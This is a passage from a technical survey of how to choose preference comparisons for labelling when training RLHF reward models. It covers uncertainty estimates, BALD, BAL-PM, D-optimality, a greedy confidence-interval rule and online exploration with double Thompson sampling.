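As before, $z_i$ is the difference in features between the two responses in pair $i$, so the sum is the Fisher information used in D-optimality. The term $\lambda I$ comes from the Gaussian prior on the weights, and $u(x,y)$ is the standard deviation of a response's score. According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), computing $u(x,y)$ takes one pass through the model plus a matrix–vector product. The weights $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$ change whenever the model does, so *RewardUQ* drops them to avoid recomputing the whole sum after every update. The simplified version gives the same weight to a past comparison with a predictable outcome as to one with an even chance, whereas the proper weights would be 0.05 at a predicted preference of 95% and 0.25 at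 50%.

### A null result on summaries

Gleave and Irving tested whether ensemble disagreement saves labels on real human judgements. They used the TL;DR dataset, which has 92,858 training pairs, each made up of two summaries of the same Reddit post. At each step, the program drew 16 pairs at random, scored them, and revealed the human label of the highest-scoring pair, until it had 4,096 labels. The reward model had 417 million parameters, and they ran every method with five random seeds.

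They compared random choice with uncertainty sampling, variance selection and a version of Thompson sampling. Variance selection is the infomax score applied to a fixed pool. Their version of Thompson sampling drew one ensemble member at random and chose the pair that member scored highest. None of these three methods significantly beat random choice on new TL;DR pairs or on comparisons of news summaries.

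The experiment could have missed a modest saving. Even with every training label, the 417M model agreed with the human label on only 62% of test pairs, 12 points above chance. The data doubled about four and a half times between 4,096 and 92,858 labels, so each doubling added at most 2.6 points on average. If progress was steady, a rule that halved the labels needed would have raised accuracy by no more than that, which is less than the ±3 points of the 95% interval around the 62% figure. Gleave and Irving also note that a program able to generate new summaries might find more informative comparisons than the pool contained.

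They then tested the uncertainty estimates directly. A human label doesn't reveal the true preference probability, so they trained one reward model on all the human labels and used it as an oracle, a simulated annotator with known probabilities. They trained an ensemble on a smaller set of labels drawn from the oracle. For each pair, they compared the variance between the members' predictions with the ensemble's error, the distance between its predicted probability and the oracle's. The rank correlation between variance and error was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42, which implies that estimated uncertainty explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. The correlation also rose modestly with model size, and the researchers speculated that an ensemble of thousands might be good enough.

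A correlation of 0.36 is less bad than it looks, because even a perfect estimate gives only the typical size of an error. On any one pair the actual error may be small by luck. Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026), in *POETS*, prove a ceiling for the case in which errors are Gaussian and the predicted variance $v$ is exactly right. Under their assumptions, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between $v$ and the squared error works out as

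$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(v)}{3\,\text{Var}(v) + 2\,\mathbb{E}[v]^2}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sqrt 3} \approx 0.58$$

If the standard deviation of $v$ across pairs is half its mean, even a perfect estimate reaches a correlation of only 0.30. Gleave and Irving used a rank correlation and a different measure of error, so this limit does not apply exactly to their result. Still, a low correlation can mean that the pairs differ little in uncertainty, and then no selection rule would help much.

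### Similar members and noisy labels

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model. They conjectured a trade-off in which staying close to that model lets fine-tuning work with few labels but also makes the members share its mistakes. They suggested pretraining several smaller language models instead.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) supports this explanation. In that study, one reward model scored several responses, and other reward models then scored the response it had rated highest. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model as the first also overrated that response, compared with reward models from separate pretraining runs. An ensemble fine-tuned from a single pretrained model would therefore show little disagreement about such a response, even though its score is too high.

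However, an ensemble's uncertainty can still be useful when its members share a pretrained model. Osband and colleagues tested selection on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark, using BERT, a pretrained model with about 100 million parameters. At each training step, the program chose 4 of 40 candidate examples. Selection with the epinet needed about half the labels to match a model trained on the full dataset. Ordinary ensembles and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, also saved labels. The tasks were classification problems, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and annotators probably disagree less about those than about which summary is better. Menet and colleagues tested an ensemble with a shared base model on molecule design. The correlations between its variance and squared error were 0.47 to 0.50, close to their ceiling, but a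 program computed the scores, so there was no annotator noise.

Gleave and Irving's other explanation was label noise. Annotators nearly all agree on some pairs of summaries and split almost evenly on others. Uncertainty sampling favours the evenly split pairs, and these differences in noise can hide the smaller differences in epistemic uncertainty. Label noise explains the failure of uncertainty sampling better than that of variance selection, which is designed to ignore noise. It could still have affected variance selection indirectly, by making the labels on the chosen pairs less useful for training.

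### Calibration does not show which labels to buy

In Gleave and Irving's experiment, the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated. For example, among pairs with a predicted preference near 70%, the prediction was right about 70% of the time. This kind of calibration concerns total uncertainty, so a model can be equally well calibrated whether it predicts 70% because annotators disagree or because it lacks data.

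One way to separate the two is to have the model predict several labels together. In the earlier example, half the ensemble's members predict 10% for query B and half predict 90%. Suppose that one of these predictions is right. The ensemble's average is 50%, so on a single label it scores the same as a single model that always predicts 50%. If two annotators answer the query, however, the ensemble gives them an 82% chance of agreeing, while the single model treats their answers as independent and gives them a 50% chance. The expected log loss on both labels together is 1.16 for the ensemble and 1.39 for the single model. Dwaracherla and colleagues ran a joint test of this type after 40,000 queries. Their ensemble and a single reward model had similar losses on individual labels, but the ensemble did much better on the joint test.

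*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, compares four methods on accuracy and calibration:

| Method | Source of the different scores | Where the uncertainty lies |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks with different starting weights | Heads only |
| LoRA ensemble | 8 sets of small trainable additions to the language model | All layers |
| Dropout with DPO | 20 random masks on the final features | Final features |
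| Laplace linear head | Gaussian distribution over the weights | Last layer |

The experiments use three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs each. Some runs start from general-purpose Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Others start from Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The test set is RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models.

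To compare methods, *RewardUQ* gives each response a score interval and calls a prediction confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. With accuracy $a$, a share $c_T$ of predictions that are confident and right, and a share $c_F$ that are confident and wrong, the ranking score is

$$\frac{c_T}{a + 0.2(1-a)} - \frac{c_F}{(1-a) + 0.2a}$$

At 80% accuracy, the penalty for a confident error is about 2.3 times the credit for a confident correct prediction. The Laplace head ranked highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on one of the three datasets. Model size and the starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The Laplace head and the ensemble of heads did much better when they started from a reward model, because they cannot change the features they receive. When they started from a general-purpose model, they did worse than the LoRA and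 dropout methods, which adjust the language model itself. Improvements shrank as models grew, which the study attributes to overconfidence.

In the study, calibration differed little between methods. The average gap between predicted and observed preference frequencies was typically below 0.10. The distance by which observed frequencies fell outside the predicted bounds was typically below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the general-purpose 32B model.

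These figures are of little help in deciding which labels to buy. The bound error counts only violations of the bounds, so a model that always gave bounds of 0% and 100% would score perfectly. The ranking score can penalise a model for being justifiably certain. A model that has learned precisely that annotators split 55 to 45 has narrow intervals, so it makes a confident prediction and is wrong 45% of the time. *RewardUQ* does not test whether any of the methods saves labels. Its best starting models had also already been trained on 26 million preference pairs, far more than a typical selection study tries to save.

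*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether uncertainty identifies unreliable scores. Its reward models predict numerical ratings instead of preferences. Each method ranks the test items by uncertainty, and the researchers measure how well the method predicts ratings on the half it is most certain about. Their own method, UARM, predicts a range of possible ratings and adjusts the range on held-out data so that it contains the true rating about 90% of the time. The table gives the share of rating variance explained ($R^2$) on three datasets.

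| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, random half | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Dropout | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Ensemble | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| UARM | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

Dropout and ensembles did only slightly better than a random half. On UltraFeedback, the ensemble's mean squared error was 0.47, against 1.48 for the random half, but most of this difference came from keeping items with similar ratings. The two figures together imply that the ratings had a variance of about 1.3 in the ensemble's half and 3.4 in the random half. UARM's advantage does not show that it would choose better queries, because the width of its range includes disagreement among raters. This width helps identify rewards to distrust during training, but sending annotators the items with the widest ranges could repeat the mistake of uncertainty sampling.

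Training on binary labels may harm calibration. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* points out that a 51% preference and a 99% preference can produce the same label, and recommends training on graded confidence from AI judges. The most information is lost when each pair has only one label. Label frequencies across many similar pairs can still show the difference if each label is one person's judgement, but not if each label records the majority view.

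### Poor estimates or a poor acquisition score

Poor uncertainty estimates can explain part of Gleave and Irving's null result, but probably not all of it. If informativeness is normally distributed across pairs, the best of 16 random pairs is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. A score correlated at 0.36 with informativeness would pick pairs averaging about 0.64 standard deviations above the mean, roughly a third of the possible gain. This calculation treats a pair's error as a measure of its informativeness, which is only approximately right. It suggests that even the weak estimates gave a small benefit, which an experiment with such a narrow range of accuracy could easily have missed. BALD, with a different ensemble, also failed on the same summary data in Melo and colleagues' experiments, so the data or the scores may also have contributed to the null result.

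Researchers can separate the effects of the uncertainty estimate and the acquisition score by varying one at a time, as Osband and colleagues did on GLUE. With variance as the score, the epinet learned faster than an ensemble, and the ensemble faster than dropout, so the quality of the estimate mattered. With the epinet fixed, BALD and variance performed almost identically. Choosing examples at random with the epinet did much worse, which rules out the network design as the source of the gain. On preference data, Dwaracherla and colleagues found that infomax and double Thompson sampling gave very different results with the same type of ensemble. A disappointing result can therefore come from the score even when the uncertainty estimates are informative.

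An oracle allows a more direct test because it gives the true preference probabilities, so a program can select pairs by the model's actual error instead of its estimated uncertainty. If selecting by actual error beats random choice and selecting by variance does not, the problem is the uncertainty estimates. If neither beats random choice, better estimates would not help, and the problem is either the score used to rank pairs or a pool whose pairs are similarly informative. Gleave and Irving proposed checking the pool by repeatedly adding whichever label most improves accuracy on held-out data, then measuring how much even this rule improves on random choice.

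## Choosing from a fixed pool to train a reward model

After Gleave and Irving's null result, other researchers kept selecting from fixed pools but changed the acquisition score. Melo and colleagues added a term that favours unfamiliar prompts, Shen and colleagues scored whole batches by their Fisher information, and Zhao and Jun prioritised pairs whose winner is still in doubt. All three groups label pairs in batches, where redundant choices can waste many labels.

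### Why batches fill up with near-duplicates

Ideally, a program would collect one label, retrain the reward model, and score the whole pool again. For 24,000 labels, that would mean retraining 24,000 times while annotators waited. Melo and colleagues instead collect 320 labels at a time, which reduces this to 75 rounds and lets many annotators work at once.

The obvious way to fill a batch is to take the 320 pairs with the highest BALD scores. This values the batch at the sum of its pairs' individual gains, which is too high if two pairs would teach the model the same thing. For query B in the earlier example, four ensemble members predict 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, giving an expected gain of 0.53 bits. Suppose the pool also contains a near-copy of B with the same four predictions, such as another pair of summaries of the same post, and a query D with predictions of 0.15, 0.85, 0.15 and 0.85.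 D's own gain is only 0.39 bits, but it separates members that agree on B.

| Batch | Sum of individual gains | Gain from both labels together |
|---|---|---|
| B and its near-copy | 1.06 bits | 0.74 bits |
| B and D | 0.92 bits | 0.92 bits |

BALD ranks the first batch higher, although the near-copy adds only 0.21 bits after B, while D adds 0.39. *Budget-constrained Active Learning to Effectively De-censor Survival Data* (2025) notes that BALD can do worse than random choice if the pool has too little diversity.

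The method in *BatchBALD* avoids this double counting by scoring the joint gain of the whole batch. One of the paper's experiments used a classifier of handwritten digits and a pool with added copies of the images. To reach 90% accuracy, BALD needed 120 labels with no copies, 160 with one copy of each image, 280 with two and 300 with four. BatchBALD needed 100 labels in each case.

However, an exact joint score requires a probability for every possible combination of labels, and 320 binary labels have about 2 × 10⁹⁶ combinations. BatchBALD reduces the work by adding items one at a time and sampling the combinations, but Melo and colleagues consider even this impractical for preference data. A joint score also doesn't rule out similar choices. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) gives an example in which BatchBALD picks two similar points because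 the labels around them are noisy. But when labels are noisy, asking nearly the same question twice adds information, as the near-copy of B shows, so repetition is not always a mistake.

### How BAL-PM spreads its choices

The method of Melo and colleagues, the Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling (BAL-PM), keeps the BALD score and adds a term for how thinly the chosen prompts cover the area around prompt $x$:

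$$\text{Score}(x,y_1,y_2) = \text{BALD}(x,y_1,y_2) + w\,e(x), \qquad e(x) = \log D(x) - \psi\big(n(x)+1\big)$$

Before any labelling, a frozen language model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, so that similar prompts lie close together. $D(x)$ is twice the distance from $x$ to its 13th nearest neighbour, and $n(x)$ is the number of already chosen prompts within that neighbour's distance of $x$. The digamma function $\psi$ grows roughly like a logarithm, and $w$ is a fixed weight. $e(x)$ is therefore high for an isolated prompt with few chosen prompts nearby. Melo and colleagues derived $e(x)$ from an estimate of the entropy of the chosen prompts, which increases as the prompts spread out.

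The program builds each batch as follows:

1. It trains an ensemble of small networks on the labels collected so far.
2. It computes the BALD score of every pair in the pool.
3. It moves the pair with the highest combined score into the batch.
4. It adds one to $n(x)$ for every prompt whose neighbourhood contains the chosen prompt. The BALD scores stay the same.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the batch holds 320 pairs.
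6. Annotators label the batch, and the program trains a new ensemble from fresh random weights.

Step 4 only involves counting, so the program can adjust the scores after every choice without retraining. If a neighbourhood already contains $n$ chosen prompts, choosing another lowers $e(x)$ by $1/(n+1)$. The experiments weight $e(x)$ by 0.01, so the first choice in a neighbourhood lowers the scores of the remaining pairs there by 0.01, and the second lowers them by a further 0.005.

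Suppose two pairs of summaries of the same post have BALD scores of 0.050 and 0.049, and a pair from an unrelated post scores 0.045. If all three start with the same $e(x)$, BAL-PM first picks the pair with 0.050. That lowers the second pair's score by 0.01, to the equivalent of 0.039, so BAL-PM next picks the pair from the unrelated post. Plain BALD would have picked both pairs from the first post.

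The program measures distances across the whole pool because the first few hundred chosen prompts are too sparse to show which regions are crowded. On Reddit summaries, this approach needed about 20% fewer labels than an estimator that used only the chosen prompts. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that nonsensical prompts could receive high scores if the language model scatters them instead of grouping them. A pool collected from the web would probably contain more such prompts than a curated dataset.

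### BAL-PM's savings on human labels

The main test used the same pool as Gleave and Irving, the 92,858 human-labelled pairs of Reddit summaries in the TL;DR dataset. Each run began with 320 labels, and the researchers repeated every method with five random seeds. The ensemble used a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters, and the researchers measured the average log-likelihood it gave to human labels it had not seen. They used two test sets, one of 50,719 TL;DR pairs and one of 2,284 comparisons of summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles (CNN/DM). The news articles were out-of-distribution, meaning they were a different kind of text from the training data.

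| Method | Labels saved on TL;DR | Labels saved on CNN/DM | Distinct prompts in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALD | None | Some | About 70% |
| BAL-PM | 33% (factor of 1.5) | 68% (factor of 3.1) | Nearly all, for most of the run |

The TL;DR pool makes duplicates likely because it has only about 14,000 distinct posts, with six to seven pairs per post on average. A typical BALD batch of 320 pairs covered roughly 224 posts, and BALD's first batch included some posts more than ten times. Adding the entropy term also improved two other selection methods, one based on dropout and one that picked responses with extreme rewards, which supports the view that redundancy had hurt their performance.

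Redundancy is a weaker explanation for Gleave and Irving's null result. Their program chose each pair from a new random draw of 16, so it was unlikely to pick the same post repeatedly. The narrow range of accuracy in their experiment and the weak uncertainty estimates remain more likely causes.

The saving depended on the BALD score as well as on diversity. When Melo and colleagues removed the BALD score and kept only the entropy term, performance fell. It also fell sharply when they replaced BALD with plain uncertainty sampling. They attribute this second drop to label noise, since annotators in datasets like these typically agree only 60–75% of the time. BAL-PM also beat three versions of BALD that choose pairs at random, with probabilities based on their scores. These methods avoid filling a batch with only the top-scoring pairs, but they don't check whether two pairs are alike.

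Part of the saving may still depend on the repeated posts. If every post had the same number of pairs, 9,600 random labels would cover about 7,200 posts, while BAL-PM could cover up to 9,600. A developer could get the same coverage without an acquisition score by choosing posts at random and labelling one pair from each. Melo and colleagues did not test this baseline, so their results don't show how much of the 33% saving it would achieve. The coverage advantage is also limited, because BAL-PM can use up all 14,000 posts in as few as 44 batches.

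The label counts exclude a validation set of 33,083 human labels, which the researchers used to decide when to stop training the ensemble and to tune the entropy term. Every method used the stopping rule, but random selection has no settings to tune. A developer trying to use 16,000 labels instead of 24,000 would not normally have another 33,083. Precise tuning may not be essential, since BAL-PM still performed well when the weight $w$ was about ten times too high or too low.

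With 24,000 labels, BAL-PM matched a reward model trained on the full pool of 92,858. The ratio of these numbers, 3.9, does not measure the labels saved over random choice, because random choice may also match the full pool long before every pair is labelled. The factor of 3.1 on CNN/DM also needs some caution, because the test set has only 2,284 comparisons and the reported error bars cover the variation between training runs but not the variation from using a different test set. The TL;DR saving, by contrast, was nearly the same when Melo and colleagues used much larger frozen models.

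Melo and colleagues did not use the resulting reward models to train a language model. They argue that better likelihood should lead to better responses, and support this with a toy simulation in which prompts and responses are numbers between 0 and 1. Reward models trained on more data had higher likelihood and were better at picking the best of several responses. But the simulation varied only the amount of data, so it does not test whether labels chosen by BAL-PM have the same effect.

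### Fisher information with a simulated annotator

*Active Reward Modeling* (Shen et al., ICML 2025) tested D-optimality, which scores a batch of pairs by a determinant. The determinant discounts redundant pairs within the batch, so the method needs no separate diversity term. The paper also tested a "past-aware" version, which adds the information from existing labels before computing the determinant, so a pair that resembles one from an earlier batch gets little credit.

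The prompts came from two public Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. For training, Shen and colleagues had 40,000 prompts with ten responses each. To keep the cost down, they used existing open-source reward models, which they call golden reward models, as the annotator instead of people. Three language models, with 2, 7 and 8 billion parameters, supplied the features, and the reward model was a small network on top.

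In each round, the program drew 500 prompts at random. Ten responses can form 45 pairs, so this gave 22,500 possible comparisons, of which the program kept a random 20,000 as candidates. It then chose between 125 and 1,000 of them for labelling and retrained the small network. Besides random choice, D-optimality competed with these rules:

| Rule | Which comparisons it selects |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | Those with predictions closest to 50% |
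| Maximum difference | Those with the largest predicted gap in reward |
| Design-matrix determinant | A batch with widely varying feature differences, whatever the predictions |
| Coreset | A small subset meant to train nearly the same model as the full pool |
| BatchBALD | A batch with a large joint information gain |

The test used 2,000 new prompts with 500 responses each. Shen and colleagues measured how closely the trained reward model's ranking of each prompt's responses matched the golden model's ranking. They also recorded the golden model's score for the response that the trained model ranked highest.

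Both versions of D-optimality outperformed random choice and the other rules on both measures, and their results varied less across the five random seeds. The paper reports the gains as learning curves, not as a percentage of labels saved, so they can't be compared directly with BAL-PM's 33%.

In a small simulation with two features, uncertainty sampling compared points with similar rewards, and the maximum-difference rule compared extreme points with many others. D-optimality chose varied points and often compared several of them with the same anchor point. Shen and colleagues conclude that D-optimality balances exploring the feature space against choosing comparisons with uncertain outcomes.

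Smaller batches helped D-optimality but had no clear effect on the other rules. Since the determinant already accounts for overlap within a batch, the benefit probably comes from more frequent retraining, which keeps the features and predicted preferences up to date. Retraining the small network on 10,000 labels takes a few minutes, so small batches add little computing time.

Shen and colleagues also allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts. This made learning more efficient in most cases and helped all the selection methods, uncertainty sampling most. The reason may be that two responses to the same prompt with similar rewards often have similar features, so comparing them provides little information. Responses to different prompts can have very different features even when their rewards are similar.

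Human annotators might find comparisons across prompts difficult. They would have to decide, for example, whether a refusal to help with a burglary is better than an answer to a question about cooking. A golden reward model can always label these comparisons, because it scores every response. But reward models usually learn from comparisons within a prompt, which don't determine how the scores for one prompt compare with those for another. The golden model's labels may therefore reflect arbitrary differences in how it scales scores for different prompts, and the size of the benefit with human annotators remains uncertain.

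### Comparisons whose winner is still in doubt

Zhao and Jun object that D-optimality can use labels on pairs whose winner is already clear. They make the same objection to G-optimality, a related criterion that reduces the largest uncertainty about any one pair's reward difference.

To correct this, they divide the uncertainty about each pair by the size of its reward difference. If a share $\lambda_i$ of the labels goes to pair $i$, the best allocation minimises

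$$\max_{i}\;\frac{\sqrt{z_i^\top H(\lambda)^{-1} z_i}}{|z_i^\top\theta^*|}$$

where $z_i$ is the difference in features between the pair's responses, $\theta^*$ are the true weights, and $H(\lambda)$ is the average Fisher information per label. The numerator is proportional to the standard error of the estimated reward difference, and G-optimality uses the numerator alone. The denominator is the true reward difference. Halving it doubles the ratio, so restoring the ratio requires half the standard error, or about four times as many labels.

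The true reward differences aren't known in advance, so Zhao and Jun give an algorithm that works in rounds, removing pairs once their winner is clear and concentrating the remaining labels on the rest. They prove that the main term in the number of labels it needs is within logarithmic factors and a constant factor of the minimum for any method that reliably predicts every winner. The constant depends on the largest reward difference. It is about 2.8 if no difference exceeds 3 points, and about 19 if the limit is 5 points.

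The greedy rule proposed for practical use is based on the simpler score described earlier, the half-width of a pair's confidence interval minus the size of its estimated reward difference. The half-width resembles the criterion behind D- and G-optimality, and uncertainty sampling uses the estimated difference.

The test of the greedy rule used human labels from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. A frozen language model with about 2 billion parameters supplied the features, and training adjusted only a linear layer on top. Labels were added in batches of 50, and results were averaged over 50 runs with different splits of the data. The test compared the greedy rule with random choice, uncertainty sampling, D-optimality, a rule that picks the widest confidence interval, and selective sampling, which goes through the pairs in random order and queries those with a low enough lower confidence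 bound.

Reward models trained on pairs chosen by the greedy rule predicted held-out human preferences more accurately than those trained with any other method, including random choice. D-optimality did well early but then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and eventually came close to the greedy rule. Zhao and Jun attribute the slowdown to their D-optimality baseline ignoring the labels it collects. This explanation is incomplete, because their formula for the baseline weights each pair by its predicted preference, which depends on the labels. Like Shen and colleagues, they show their results as curves and do not report by what factor selection reduced labelling.

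The first version of *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment* (February 2026) also included two datasets labelled by AI judges, UltraFeedback and Nectar. The greedy rule led throughout on UltraFeedback. It had a clear early lead on Nectar, but uncertainty sampling later caught up.

The current version adds a test of whether the reward models choose better responses. A language model wrote eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and each trained reward model picked the one it scored highest. Two much stronger reward models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, then judged the picks. If $\bar r_{\text{greedy}}$ is the average judge score with the greedy rule, $\bar r_{\text{other}}$ the average with a competing method, and $\bar r_{\text{rand}}$ the average for a randomly picked response, the relative improvement is

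$$100 \times \frac{\bar r_{\text{greedy}} - \bar r_{\text{other}}}{\bar r_{\text{other}} - \bar r_{\text{rand}}}$$

For example, suppose a random response scores 10, the response chosen by the model trained with D-optimality scores 12, and the response chosen by the model trained with the greedy rule scores 12.1. The relative improvement is then 5%.

Both judges rated the greedy rule above all five competitors at each of three labelling budgets. The improvement was largest over selective sampling and smaller over D-optimality, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. The measure exaggerates the lead over weak competitors, because the denominator is small when a method barely beats a random response. It also compares quality at a fixed budget, so it doesn't measure how much labelling the rule saves.

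Zhao and Jun tested the round-based algorithm only on synthetic data, with 100 pairs and 15 features. Sixty pairs were easy, with large reward differences. The other forty had small differences and, apart from the feature combination that determines the true reward, all varied along the same line. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on these forty similar pairs and left wide confidence intervals on many easy ones. Even after 20,000 labels, it had found a clear winner for a much smaller share of pairs than the other methods had.

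### How the metric and the pool affect the gain

| | Melo and colleagues | Shen and colleagues | Zhao and Jun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | People | Reward models | People |
| Batch size | 320 | 125 to 1,000 | 50 |
| Outcomes | Log-likelihood | Ranking; best of 500 | Accuracy; best of 8 |
| Gain over random choice | 33% or 68% fewer labels | Better curves, no percentage | Better curves, no percentage |

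In all three studies, the language model stays frozen and only a small network or linear layer is trained on the labels, so repeated retraining takes little compute. This may also change how many labels query selection saves, because a small network that receives good features has less to learn than a full language model and may stop improving after fewer labels. None of the studies used the selected labels to train a language model to write responses. The best-of-500 and best-of-8 tests come closest, but the models that wrote those responses were not trained on the labels.

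Whether a method appears to work can depend on the test data. Melo and colleagues tested the same reward models on new TL;DR pairs and on news summaries, and BALD beat random choice only on the news summaries. The likelihood measure can also improve without any gain in accuracy. Melo and colleagues defend the measure because it accounts for how strongly people prefer one response. That is useful for some purposes, but a system that only picks the highest-scoring response depends on the ranking alone.

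D-optimality was the best method in Shen and colleagues' experiments but did worse than the greedy rule in Zhao and Jun's. The two results are compatible, because Shen and colleagues did not test a rule that combines the width of the interval with how evenly matched the two responses are. Their reward model also had several trainable layers, so the features used for D-optimality improved as labels arrived, whereas Zhao and Jun's features stayed fixed. The studies also used different annotators and outcome measures, which makes it harder still to say which method would save more labels in a new project.

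The saving also depends on how redundant the pool is. BAL-PM's entropy term should help most in a pool like TL;DR, which has several pairs per post, and less when every prompt is distinct. A pool can also be redundant without repeated prompts. In Zhao and Jun's synthetic data, for example, the forty hard pairs were different comparisons that mostly tested the same thing. Removing duplicate text would not fix this kind of redundancy, but a criterion based on the reward model's features, such as D-optimality, can detect it if the features reflect what annotators care about.

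## Choosing response pairs while a reward model learns online

In the fixed-pool studies, the responses existed before selection began. A program that samples its own responses has far more comparisons to choose from, and can use each batch of labels to decide which pairs to label next. Two papers from largely the same team at Google DeepMind report the largest savings from this approach, about tenfold in 2024 and more than tenfold in 2026. The 2024 paper compares selected pairs with random pairs from the same language model, while the 2026 paper compares a complete online system with offline training.

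### Picking two responses out of 100

In each round of their experiment, Dwaracherla and colleagues draw 32 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, writes 100 responses to each prompt, and an exploration rule picks two of them. A simulated annotator built on the much larger Gemini Pro labels the 32 pairs, and the program updates its reward model before the next round. The reward model is a small network that takes Gemini Nano's frozen features as input.

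The random baseline, which they call passive exploration, compares two different responses sampled from Gemini Nano. Boltzmann exploration uses the scores of a single reward model, with no estimate of uncertainty. It picks response $n$ with probability

$$q_n = \frac{e^{r_n/\tau}}{\sum_{m} e^{r_m/\tau}}$$

and then picks a second response from those left. Here $r_n$ is the predicted score and the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the rule favours high scores. With three responses scored 2, 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 0.1, the rule almost always compares the top two. The other two rules, infomax and double Thompson sampling, use an ensemble of 10 small networks.

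The researchers test a reward model by using it to pick the best of 100 new Gemini Nano responses to each of 2,048 held-out prompts. The simulated annotator compares each pick with an ordinary Gemini Nano response, and the win rate is the average of the annotator's preference probabilities. The researchers repeat each experiment with five random seeds.

Double Thompson sampling reached the highest win rates. It needed roughly 3,000 queries to match the win rate that passive exploration reached after 30,000. Boltzmann exploration worked best at low temperatures, where it compares the responses that already look best. It was the strongest rule the team found that used only a single score per response, but it still fell well short of double Thompson sampling.

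Most of the ensemble's advantage probably came from the choice of pairs rather than from more accurate scoring, because it predicted individual labels no better than a single model. The paper illustrates the difference with two responses to one prompt, of which the simulated annotator prefers the first 57.5% of the time. Double Thompson sampling and Boltzmann exploration both predicted at some point that the second was better. The ensemble's confidence interval still included the right answer, and double Thompson sampling eventually corrected the error, while Boltzmann exploration did not. This is a single example, and choosing the wrong response does little harm when the preference is so close to even.

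### How firm the 2024 figure is

Gemini Nano never changed, so random pairs collected online came from the same distribution as random pairs collected all at once. This makes the comparison with passive exploration a fair test of selection in one respect, because none of the tenfold saving can come from training on fresher responses.

The training procedure may have inflated the measured saving, though. The reward model trained only on the 3,200 most recent labels, so double Thompson sampling was still using all its labels after 3,000 queries, while passive exploration had dropped almost 90% of its labels after 30,000. The dropped labels had already shaped the network's weights, but passive exploration might have reached the same win rate with fewer queries if it had kept training on them.

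The query counts also leave out the labels used for tuning. The researchers tried five strengths of regularisation and three numbers of training steps per round. For the ensembles, they also tried three settings for how widely the members' scores differ. A full search would cover 45 combinations for an ensemble and 15 for a single model. Such a search is practical with a simulator, but a developer paying people could not collect thousands of new labels for each setting.

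All the learning curves eventually flattened. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the reward model, but they saw no substantial improvement from wider networks, with up to 2,048 units per layer instead of 128. Other possible causes are the frozen features, the short memory for labels, and the frozen language model, Gemini Nano, whose responses are all the reward model can choose from. A flat baseline curve also makes the tenfold figure sensitive to small errors in the win rate.

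### The 2026 system

In the later system, Asghari and colleagues train the language model as well. They start from a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model that has had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. Their 202,000 prompts come from an internal Google collection and cover writing, coding, mathematics, science and other subjects. They use 200,000 for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final test. Each training prompt receives at most one label.

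The system repeats these steps:

1. The current language model writes 16 responses to each of 64 new prompts. It samples each token from the five most probable ones, which makes the responses differ.
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs per prompt, 100 ensemble members predict which response the annotator will prefer. The program chooses the pair whose predictions have the highest variance.
3. A simulated annotator, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, calculates a preference probability for each chosen pair and draws a label at random from it.
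4. The 64 labels update the main reward model, which gives each response a single score, including the language-model layers it is built on. The ensemble members then learn from the same labels while those layers stay frozen.
5. The main reward model supplies the training signal for the language model. For each prompt, the language model learns from the labelled pair and from the pair with the highest and lowest predicted scores.
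6. The language model takes a further training step on 64 new prompts, for which the pairs come from the predicted scores alone.

The ensemble therefore selects the response pairs to label, and the main reward model turns those labels into the training signal for the language model. Collecting 200,000 labels takes 3,125 cycles. In the final test, the trained model and the original Gemma model each answer the 1,000 held-out prompts, choosing the most probable token at each step. The win rate is the simulated annotator's average probability of preferring the trained model's answer.

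### Keeping online training from collapsing

Online training of this kind tends to fail after a while. In Asghari and colleagues' experiments, earlier online algorithms improved over a number of batches and then became sharply worse. Returning to an earlier version of the model or lowering the learning rate limited the decline, but neither worked as well as the team's solution, which they call an affirmative nudge.

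For a pair of responses $y$ and $y'$, the language model's update is

$$\Big(p(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac12 + \epsilon\Big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

minus a penalty for moving away from a running average of the model's own recent parameters. Here $p$ is the reward model's predicted preference, and the gradient points in the direction that makes $y$ more likely. The nudge $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. The system applies the formula to each pair in both orders, so that each response takes a turn as $y$.

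Suppose the reward model gives the first response a 70% chance of winning. Without the nudge, the first response gets a signal of +0.20 and the second gets −0.20. A nudge of 0.02 changes these to +0.22 and −0.18. The two signals no longer cancel, so on average the language model becomes slightly more likely to write the kind of response it has just written. This probably helps because a negative signal makes some text less likely without specifying what should replace it. Over thousands of updates, equal positive and negative signals could move probability towards text that neither the annotator nor the reward model has seen.

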